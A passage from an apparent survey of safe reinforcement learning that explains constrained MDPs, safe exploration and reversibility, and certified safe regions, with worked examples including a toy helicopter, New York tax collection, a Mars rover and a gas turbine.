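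With many states, the same calculation becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

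Here $c$ is the cost and $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The second line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other steps. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total visits to $s$ gives the probability of taking $a$ in $s$. This is the usual linear programme for an MDP with one constraint added, as Geibel explains in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006). Altman extended the approach to infinitely many states in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994).

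The optimal policy usually needs little randomness. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a 1996 result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one limit and the same discount factor for rewards and costs, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state. In Geibel's tests on randomly generated MDPs of up to 50 states, the optimal policies rarely randomised.

Another way to solve the problem is to charge the agent a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. The resulting objective, called the Lagrangian, is

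$$L = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d),$$

where $C$ is the total cost of a run. In the example, the agent always picks A if the price is below 6 and always picks B if it is above 6. At exactly 6 both actions are worth 4 after the charge, so the agent is indifferent and the limit settles the mixture. The highest value of $L$ that the agent can reach is 6 when $\lambda = 5$, 5.2 when $\lambda = 6$ and 5.6 when $\lambda = 8$. The lowest of these maxima equals the constrained optimum, and Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gives conditions under which the corresponding linear programmes agree in general.

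The price also measures how much reward the limit costs. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.21 would raise the expected reward by 0.06.

### What an average limit permits

The best policy in the example keeps its average cost to 0.2, but it incurs a cost of 1 every time it picks A. A limit on the expected cost permits single violations of any size if they are rare enough.

A limit on expected cost also lets safety in one situation make up for harm in another. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. In both rooms, action B gives a reward of 4 at no cost, and action A has a cost of 1. A's reward is 10 in the first room and 20 in the second. If the expected cost may be at most 0.5, the best policy picks B in the first room and A in the second. But an agent that started in the second room under the same limit could pick A at most half the time. *On constrained Markov decision processes*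 (1996) describes a similar conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from the agent's current state. The conflict disappears if each run has to meet the limit.

Geibel gives the example of a battery-powered robot that collects items. Limiting its average energy use makes little sense, because the robot should never run out of power, or should run out only with a small probability $p_0$. The requirement involving $p_0$ is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some level.

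Dolgov and Durfee had turned chance constraints into constraints on average cost using Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative cost reaches a level $c$ with probability at most $\mathbb{E}[C]/c$. If a robot has a 100-unit battery and is allowed a 5% chance of running out, keeping its average use below 5 units is enough. This test is very cautious, since a robot that used exactly 50 units on every run would fail it despite never running out. Geibel instead solved the linear programme for many different limits on the average, simulated the resulting policies, and kept the one with the highest return among those that met the chance constraint.

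Chance constraints can also cover errors in the model. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) treats the transition probabilities as uncertain. Suppose engineers think that the chance of a wrecking gust at low altitude is 1% with probability 0.9 and 3% with probability 0.1. The expected return from staying low is then 18.3 or 15.7, so they can be 90% confident that it is at least 18. A robust MDP would use only the 15.7. The flexibility of percentile optimisation makes the problem harder to solve, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the problems that are NP-hard in general. Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone (2015) used the Lagrangian to handle both chance constraints on the total cost and limits on its CVaR.

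### Collecting taxes in New York

In December 2009 the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance, which collects over $1 billion a year in overdue taxes, began using a constrained MDP to decide how to pursue debtors. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the system, which the department developed with IBM. The state summarizes about 200 facts about a taxpayer. The actions include letters, phone calls, field visits, warrants (legal claims on a debtor's assets) and levies (orders that make a bank or other third party hand over money). The law requires a warrant before a levy, so a warrant is valuable partly because it makes a later levy possible, which an MDP can take into account.

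Most of the limits were on staff time. A phone call took an estimated 0.14 hours and a field visit 0.625, and the example limits give the call centre 225 hours a day. About 300 legal and business rules also excluded particular actions for particular taxpayers. The system applied its limits each time it allocated work, so that it could solve a linear programme at each round of learning. The standard constrained MDP instead limits the costs added up over a run.

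The resulting policy was random, as expected from the theory. In one group of 1,625 similar cases, the system sent 201 to a district office and recommended no action on the rest. Abe and colleagues attribute the split to limited resources. Two taxpayers with similar records could therefore be treated differently.

The system learned from about a million past records, so it did not have to experiment on taxpayers. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports that revenue rose by $83 million, or 8.22%, from 2009 to 2010, compared with 2 to 4% in a typical year. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, and collected 22% more per warrant.

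Miller and colleagues, who worked for the department, IBM and a university, credit the system with $40–50 million of the first year's increase. They compared one year with the next and had no control group of taxpayers whom the department still handled the old way, so other changes may explain part of the increase. But some other factors probably made the increase smaller. The department was short of staff in 2010, and a new programme that matched bank accounts to debtors had already made revenue unusually high in 2009.

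### Three objections

García and Fernández object that the limit is hard to choose and that constrained methods don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They also assume that the constraint is on the return or its variance, and object that most dangers have little to do with either.

The multiplier $\lambda$ helps with choosing the limit because it shows how much reward would be lost if the limit were slightly tighter. In *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Zadorojniy and Shwartz developed a method for studying how the optimal policy and its value change with the limit. However, this kind of analysis can't determine how many crashes are acceptable.

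The objection about the short term is correct for limits on an average, but a designer can impose a stricter limit. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (2006) requires the discounted loss to stay within its limit with probability 1, and shows how to restate the problem as an ordinary MDP. A designer can enforce such a limit by including the remaining budget in the state, so that an agent with none left has to avoid costly actions. Geibel tested a version of this idea that tracked accumulated costs in intervals and penalised the agent for exceeding the limit. It did worst of the four methods compared because it greatly increased the number of states. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (Gattami, 2019) transforms a problem with peak constraints into an unconstrained one that an agent can learn without knowing the transition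 probabilities or the costs. But an agent that starts without knowing the costs can't reliably avoid them on its first attempts.

García and Fernández's third objection is the weakest, because it doesn't apply to constrained MDPs in general. They cite Geibel's 2006 paper as setting a minimum on the expected return, but the paper limits a second quantity, which has its own reward function and can be a probability of failure like the one in the chemical plant.

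The designer still has to define the cost carefully, and discounting can cause trouble. Suppose the toy helicopter incurs a cost of 1 when it is wrecked. If it starts high, descends and stays low, its expected discounted cost is only

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.083,$$

although it is certain to be wrecked eventually. A designer who set a limit of 0.1, thinking of it as a 10% chance of a wreck, would permit this policy. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledged that a discounted risk understates the real one, but considered it as a way to stop their algorithm from oscillating.

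### Keeping to the limit while learning

A planner with a correct model can solve the linear programme in advance and keep to the limit from the first step. An agent without a model has to discover which actions are costly, and the usual Lagrangian method does this by exceeding the limit. After each round, it adjusts the price according to the average cost $\bar{C}$ it has just observed:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\bar{C} - d)\big),$$

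where $\alpha$ is a step size. In the example with actions A and B, suppose the price starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 1 and the agent always takes the action that is best at the current price. It picks A for eight rounds in a row, at five times the permitted average cost, before the price passes 6. After that it switches between B and A, and A comes up about one round in five. The long-run average cost is 0.2, as required.

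Such guarantees about long-run averages are common. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) likewise presents a way to steer the long-term average reward vector into a target set. Because early violations don't affect a long-run average, these guarantees don't protect the helicopter from an early crash that could destroy it.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit while training neural networks. At each update, their algorithm looks for the policy with the best estimated return among those that meet the estimated cost limit and differ little from the current policy. Small changes matter because the agent has data only from the states that its current policy visits. The expected cost $J_C$ of the new policy then satisfies

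$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\eta$ limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected total cost, over all states, if the agent chose one action by the new policy and then returned to the old one.

The guarantee is weak at typical settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by $1400\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.07. The algorithm also solves each update only approximately, so Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost in most of their experiments, and a recovery step for when the policy still exceeds the limit.

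The algorithm did better in experiments than the bound suggests. Simulated robots earned rewards for running in a circle wider than the safe area, or for collecting apples among bombs, and the algorithm kept costs near the limit in every task. A Lagrangian learner usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. For example, its costs rose sharply while a four-legged robot learned to run. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the four-legged robot incurred huge costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The choice between A and B is similarly sensitive, since the agent switches completely from one action to the other when the penalty coefficient passes 6.

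Ray, Achiam and Amodei got a different ranking in 2019 when they introduced Safety Gym, a broader test in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. Standard algorithms with a learned penalty on cost kept closer to the cost limits than constrained policy optimisation, which exceeded them because of approximation errors. The simpler method still had to incur costs to learn the size of the penalty.

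The learned weight on the cost has since been used to train language models. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmful. One model learns to predict helpfulness, which serves as the reward, and another learns to predict harmfulness, which serves as the cost. Training maximises the expected reward under a limit on the expected cost. As in the example with two rooms, very harmless answers to some questions can offset a harmful answer to another.

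The formulation has otherwise changed little. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls a policy feasible if its expected total cost is below a threshold. Its method, like the New York tax system, avoids dangerous trials by learning from a fixed set of past runs.

### The data needed to avoid violations

Theoretical work has also addressed keeping to a limit throughout learning. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, satisfies the constraints while it learns. Its total loss of reward relative to the best permitted policy grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The agent doesn't need to know the rewards or costs in advance, but it does need to know the transition probabilities. An agent learning to fly a helicopter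 would have to know beforehand how likely each movement was to end in a crash, which is much of what safe exploration is supposed to find out. More recent work includes *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) and, for limits that apply at each step, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026).

Liu and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much more data an agent needs if its final policy may not exceed the limit at all. For runs of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

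$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ runs if the cost may exceed the limit by } \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2} \text{ runs if it may not,}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The number $\zeta$ measures how far below the limit the safest policy can stay. The first figure matches the minimum for a problem with no constraint, so a limit with a little tolerance adds almost nothing to the data required. The second is larger by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$, which is 400 for runs of 10 steps if the safest policy stays 0.5 below the limit. Even then, zero violation is a guarantee about the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, and the agent may exceed the limit during the runs it learns from.

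## Exploring only where the agent can get back

Zheng and Ratliff's agent stayed within its cost limit while learning because it knew the transition probabilities beforehand. An agent without that knowledge has to decide which unfamiliar actions to try, and under the best-known theory of exploration, it assumes that all of them are excellent. This is efficient if the agent can recover from every mistake, but disastrous otherwise. Starting around 2008, several researchers looked for ways to limit exploration to places the agent could return from.

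### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts an agent with a complete but false model of its MDP. In the model, every action in every state gives the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state that gives the same reward forever. The agent always follows the best policy for its current model. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the model's predictions for that action in that state with the observed reward and transition frequencies.

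This rule leads the agent to try whatever it has not tried enough. The best policy needs roughly $T$ steps to reach its long-run average reward. Over any stretch of $T$ steps, the agent either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of learning something new, and there is only a finite amount to learn. With probability at least $1-\delta$, R-max therefore comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

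Kearns and Singh had already proved a similar result in 1998 for an algorithm called E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), which they describe in full in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their agent treats a state as known once it has tried every action there many times. At any point, either some policy earns nearly the best return without leaving the known states, or some policy has a good chance of reaching an unknown state within $T$ steps. The agent can compute whichever of the two exists.

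R-max fails on the toy helicopter. Its model assigns the maximum reward forever to descending from low altitude, and that value stays until the agent has tried the action more than once. With three states, $T = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula in the proof requires about 14 billion trials of each action in each state. Worst-case proofs produce such large numbers, and a practical version could require far fewer trials, but a single descent from low altitude ends the learning.

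Neither theorem strictly needs ergodicity, but without it they guarantee very little. Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as its average reward from the worst starting state. For the toy helicopter that is the wrecked state, where every policy earns nothing, so an agent that crashes on its first flight still satisfies the theorem. They defend the definition by pointing out that an agent without prior knowledge can't guess the one right action in a state it will never see again, and they consider their results mainly interesting when every state is reachable from every other. E3's guarantee for discounted rewards has the same weakness, because it covers a near-optimal policy only from the state in which the agent stops, which may be the wrecked state.

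### When a state is a trap

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads to a high-reward state and the other to a low-reward state, and the agent can't leave either. It can't tell the actions apart beforehand, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward. Earlier guarantees avoid the problem by resetting the agent from time to time, by assuming ergodicity, or by judging the agent only on what it does after its mistakes, a standard that an agent trapped in the low-reward state meets perfectly.

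*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm's regret, the expected reward it gives up by not following the best policy, grows more slowly than time. An agent in a trap loses reward at every later step, so traps make the general reinforcement learning problem unlearnable.

Much of the later theory assumes that there are no traps. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, extended a lower bound on regret to MDPs that are ergodic in this broad sense. Many theorists call such MDPs "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for a stricter condition. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the assumption that an MDP is communicating as "rarely verified in practice".

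Traps also make the average result over many agents a poor predictor of what happens to any one of them. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. On the first trip, the expected reward is about 89 points for the direct route and 80 for the safe one. But a destroyed robot earns nothing more, so the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on.

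### A gas turbine with a backup controller

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to run a learning agent on industrial plants. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. A state was critical if some policy could guarantee this, but at least one action was fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.

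Their test was BurnSim, a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it also causes a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. At each step the agent can raise or lower the fuel level by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. Suppose fuel is at 0.95 and humming is at 1. The reward is about 3.6, three times the best average that any policy can sustain. But even if the agent then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming passes 10 on the fifth step and the reward falls below the fatal threshold of −1.

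An agent that looks only at the current reward would miss this danger, so Hans and colleagues gave theirs a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy leads the agent from unfamiliar states back to a known safe area. Many plants already have a cautious controller that can do this. The safety function predicts the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then switched to the backup policy. The agent first tries every action the safety function rates as safe in its starting state, then does the same in the states it has reached, and continues outwards.

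In one experiment, the backup policy was a simple rule that raised the fuel level when it was 0.4 or lower and cut it otherwise. In another, the agent learned a backup policy from 324 steps taken by a teacher. No fatal transition occurred in either run. The learned backup policy was less safe, so the agent judged more actions dangerous and explored a smaller area, but one learning method matched the optimal average reward of 1.166 with the data from either run.

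Moldovan and Abbeel later objected that this method judges safety by the best estimate and ignores how uncertain it is. A predicted minimum reward of −0.5 counts as safe whether it rests on a thousand nearby observations or on three. Hans and colleagues had listed the error of the safety function among their open questions. BurnSim is not a hard test of this, because the simulation has no randomness and only two variables.

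### Safety as a probability of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put the uncertainty into the definition of safety. Their agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It starts at a home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in some state $S_T$. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if

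$$\max_{\pi_r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\Pr\big(\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the required probability of success, whereas in most of this literature it is the permitted probability of failure. The recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. For a helicopter, the definition means it can land safely with probability $\delta$ whenever its owner ends the flight. Requiring certainty would rule out nearly everything, since some unlucky sequence of events can always break the machine.

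Moldovan and Abbeel gave counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. Under one of them, the designer lists the safe states and actions and forbids the rest. This fails for a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing each time the robot crosses it. Crossing twice is fairly safe but crossing every day for a year is not, so only a policy can be called safe or unsafe, not the bridge itself.

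The definition also requires a single return policy that works across the maps the agent considers possible, because an agent can be certain that a route home exists without knowing which route it is. For example, a robot might be in a valley with two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and be unable to tell them apart. Every map it considers possible contains a route home, but the robot has only an even chance of picking it.

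The third alternative, planning with the average of the possible models, fails less obviously. Suppose the only door back is either unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability one half, so a robot that keeps pushing eventually gets through with probability 1, even though its actual chance of getting back is only 50%.

### Making the problem tractable

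Moldovan and Abbeel proved that the exact condition is NP-hard by a reduction from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables, some of them negated. The question is whether any assignment of values makes at least one entry in every clause true. They built an MDP in which the way home passes through one state per clause, chosen from three, and the agent can leave a state only if the matching entry is true. The agent considers all assignments equally likely. If it goes out to the far end and waits there, it has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution. (The construction also allows the agent to stay at home, which is always safe, so the proof really shows that it is hard to check a given outing.)

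Their way round this was a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They replaced the uncertain transition probabilities $P$ by their averages $p$, and charged the agent a penalty wherever it is unsure:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty is zero where the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative elsewhere. The return probability calculated with this penalty provably never exceeds the true one under the agent's belief.

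Suppose the only way home is up a slope, and there is a 0.8 probability that the agent can climb it and a 0.2 probability that it never can. The penalty for each attempt is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$, and the calculated chance of return $v$ satisfies $v = 0.8 + 0.2v - 0.32$, which gives 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, and the average model without a penalty gives 1. The method therefore puts the risk of failure at 40%, twice the true 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in a grid example where one of five possible heights would block the way back.

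The return policy affects the new condition only through $v$, so the algorithm can work in two steps. It first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy from every state. It then uses linear programming to solve a constrained MDP, which gives the policy with the highest exploration bonus whose average calculated chance of return, after penalties, is at least $\delta$. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and solves both problems again. The exploration bonus can come from R-max or another optimistic method, so the constraint can be added to existing exploration methods to make them safer.

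### Getting stuck on Mars

In their main experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain, which they divided into a grid of 50 by 100 squares. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions alone, because its instructions take 16.6 minutes to arrive. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. It began with a rough height map from satellite images and measured nearby heights more precisely as it drove.

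Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The score was how much the rover reduced the map's entropy, which measures uncertainty about the heights.

| Exploration method | Reduction in map entropy |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3,214 |
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 |

The safety constraint helped the rover explore more, unlike limits on a separate cost, which reduce exploration. Without the constraint, the rover soon drove into a crater and got stuck, after which it had little left to learn. Its exploration method is efficient only if it can always drive on to the next unknown place, and the constraint preserved its ability to do so. Moldovan and Abbeel also found that the constraint increased the share of squares the agent saw on randomly generated grids.

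A constraint at level 0.98 on the average model did as badly as no constraint. In that model the rover can try the same slope again and again, so even a slope with a 1% chance of being climbable appears to guarantee a return.

The results leave some doubt about how to choose the safety level. The rover at 0.70 learned by far the most, but Moldovan and Abbeel give one figure per setting on one piece of terrain, and a rover that accepts a 30% risk may have been lucky. The guarantee also doesn't cover the whole journey, because each time the algorithm replans, it treats the rover's current position as home and allows the full risk again. If every step used up a separate 2% allowance, the chance of avoiding a trap for 100 steps would be 13%. At level 0.98, the constraint also raised planning time from 1.6 to 5.9 seconds per step, bringing the whole run to about a day.

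### What the agent has to know beforehand

The method depends on a prior belief that lets the agent learn about a place before entering it. A rover at the top of a slope can't test whether it can climb back up without first going down. It has to measure the height of the lower square from above and infer whether the climb would be too steep. It can do this because the same heights determine the moves in both directions, so evidence about one move is evidence about another. If the agent's uncertainty about each move were independent, as robust MDPs often assume for ease of computation, the first step into the unknown would always risk leaving the agent unable to return.

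In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel suggested other definitions of safety for other machines. A chemical plant might need to keep expected revenue above expenses while its settings are being explored. For a helicopter, experienced pilots can specify the speeds and angles from which it would land safely if its controls were shut off. The framework can impose several such constraints at once. Being able to return home is the most general of these definitions, and it suits a crawling robot that must not get stuck in earthquake rubble.

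As a general definition of safety, though, the ability to return home permits some harm and rules out some harmless actions. A rover that crushes a scientific instrument and drives home counts as safe if the state includes only the rover's position. If the state also includes the instrument's condition, the damage is forbidden because the rover can't return to its original state. But if the state includes the rover's tracks in the dust as well, almost every trip is unsafe. The designer therefore decides which harms count by choosing what the state includes. The definition also permits harm that heals, such as an injury to someone a household robot knocks over, because the robot can return to its original state once the person recovers.

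The rule can also make the opposite error and forbid a change for the better. The toy helicopter can't climb, so if home is high altitude, the rule would forbid descending even if no gust ever blew and flying low earned twice the reward. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the same point with the example of adding cream to coffee, which is irreversible but which few people want to reverse. It calls an MDP recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. This definition allows irreversible steps between equally good states, but it considers only harm that the reward function includes.

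### Separating danger from the way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) avoided part of the problem by measuring harm separately. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given exactly where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Each state has an unknown safety value that must stay above a threshold, and nearby states have similar values. The agent starts in a small area known to be safe. It enters a new state only if it can infer from its measurements that the state is safe, can reach it in one step from the area already cleared, and can get back through states it also judges safe.

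With high probability, the algorithm never enters a dangerous state and eventually explores everything it could have reached safely, up to a chosen accuracy. Moldovan and Abbeel had no proof of complete exploration. Because the algorithm treats danger separately from the known geography, it also doesn't need to solve a large linear programme at every step. However, the algorithm assumes that actions have certain and known effects, which would not hold for a helicopter in gusty wind.

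Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre area at the same Martian coordinates, divided into one-metre squares. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement. A version that checked only for danger soon got stuck. Another checked only for a way back, and since the known model treated Mars as flat, every square appeared to have one. The rover crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. These runs show that the approach can work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they used narrower margins of error than it requires and settings tuned to the terrain.

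### Undoing actions

Also in 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed limiting exploration to actions from which a trusted policy estimates it can recover, much as Hans and colleagues had used their backup controller. More recent work tries to learn which actions are reversible, or to reverse them afterward. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with an operation that rolls back harmful steps, and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic actions. Rolling back helps most where something like a saved copy exists, as in a simulator, but there is no such copy of a crashed helicopter.

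Software agents often have saved copies, but only of some things. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that an agent built on a language model can always discard part of its own context, while its changes to the outside world are only partly reversible. *POLAR* (2026) cites the definition from classical planning, which counts an action as reversible if some sequence of actions restores the earlier state. This is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's condition that the agent can return home, but it doesn't involve probabilities.

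Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set stricter conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition because its readers may remember it. In their draft classification of 536 tools for software agents, 115 fall into the least reversible class. They also warn that an action may do serious harm before someone compensates for its effects.

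Their experiments include a case in which undoing an action causes the harm. An agent adds a table to a database, another user enters a row in it, and the agent then deletes the table to undo its action. The database looks exactly as it did at the start, so the agent would pass any test that compares the two states, even though it has deleted the other user's work.

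## Growing a region that is certified safe

Control engineers usually want to guarantee safety beforehand rather than undo harm afterwards, so they identify a set of states in which a machine can't come to harm and keep it there. A learning agent can then explore freely within that set. From 2002 onwards, researchers adapted this idea to learning, first with safe sets calculated from a model and later with ones that grow as the agent collects data.

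### Controllers that always make progress

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) designed several controllers for each task, all of which lower a Lyapunov function $L$, and let the agent choose only among them. Lyapunov functions are a standard tool for proving that a system settles down. They give each state a number that falls as the system moves, much as a rolling ball loses energy to friction until it stops. If every controller either reaches the goal region or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$ at each step, the system reaches the goal from state $s$ within $L(s)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up.

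For example, if a robot starts 10 metres from its charger and every permitted controller brings it at least half a metre closer per step, it will arrive within 20 steps and never be more than 10 metres away, even if it picks controllers at random. The agent only has to learn which sequence of controllers performs best. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so it holds from the first step and for almost any learning algorithm.

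The guarantee is weaker if chance affects the outcome. If each step has only some minimum probability of lowering $L$, and $L$ has an upper limit, the robot still eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. But there is no fixed limit on how long this takes, and the robot may move further from the goal first.

In simulations of four control problems, including swinging a pendulum upright, Perkins and Barto found that their agents performed reasonably from the start and learned faster. They acknowledged that a suitable Lyapunov function can be hard to find, and that restricting the agent to controllers that lower it may exclude better ones. The approach mainly suits tasks such as reaching a region, staying in it or following a path. The designer must also know enough about the system to prove that every controller lowers $L$. Chow, Nachum and colleagues later applied Lyapunov functions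 to constrained MDPs in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), aiming to satisfy the constraints both during and after training.

### A backup controller at the boundary

Reachability analysis restricts the agent less. It calculates every state from which some controller can avoid danger forever, despite any disturbance within given bounds. Suppose a falling helicopter's rotors can decelerate it at 4 metres per second squared, but a downdraught can reduce that by up to 1. In the worst case it decelerates at 3 metres per second squared, so stopping from a speed of $v$ takes $v^2/6$ metres. At 6 metres per second it needs 6 metres to stop, so it is safe at a height of 7 metres but not at 5.

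The general calculation treats control as a game against the disturbance. The safety value $V(x)$ of a state $x$ is the smallest distance from danger that the system will ever reach if the controller tries to keep that distance large and the disturbance tries to make it small. For the falling helicopter, $V$ is the height minus $v^2/6$, which is 1 at a height of 7 metres. The agent follows a simple rule:

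$$\text{use } \begin{cases} \text{any action} & \text{if } V(x) > 0,\\ \text{the safest action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learning algorithm can therefore take any action inside the region, and the backup controller takes over only at the boundary. The method also provides the backup controller, which some other methods assume is already available. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) objects to that assumption because it isn't clear how to find such a controller.

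In 2011, Gillula and Tomlin used reachability to protect a learning system. Gillula's thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, describes a test in which a real quadrotor, a four-rotor helicopter, had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. It started with only bounds on the vehicle's behaviour.

The size of the safe region depends heavily on the chosen bounds. If the downdraught could cancel 2 of the helicopter's 4 units of braking instead of 1, stopping from 6 metres per second would take 9 metres, and the state at 7 metres would no longer be safe. If it could cancel all 4, no falling helicopter would be safe at any height. A cautious bound can therefore leave the agent almost no safe states in which to learn, while an optimistic one makes the guarantee false. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in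 Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, addressed this by estimating the worst disturbances from flight data. Their quadrotor stayed safe while learning to control its altitude better than their hand-tuned controller did.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find $V$, which the usual methods calculate on a grid of states. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the helicopter's height and speed, 100 million for four variables, and $10^{24}$ for the 12 variables that describe a rigid aircraft's position, orientation and motion. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a computation with four variables that took three days, and describes exact computation with more than five as intractable.

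### Predicting with a margin of error

To learn a bound from data, the agent needs an estimate of how uncertain its predictions are. Many researchers used Gaussian processes for this. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. This covariance is usually large for nearby points and small for distant ones, so measuring the function at one point also gives information about its values nearby.

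If the function has mean zero before any data, then after one measurement $y$ at $x_1$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predicted mean and variance at $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\, y, \qquad \sigma_1^2(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

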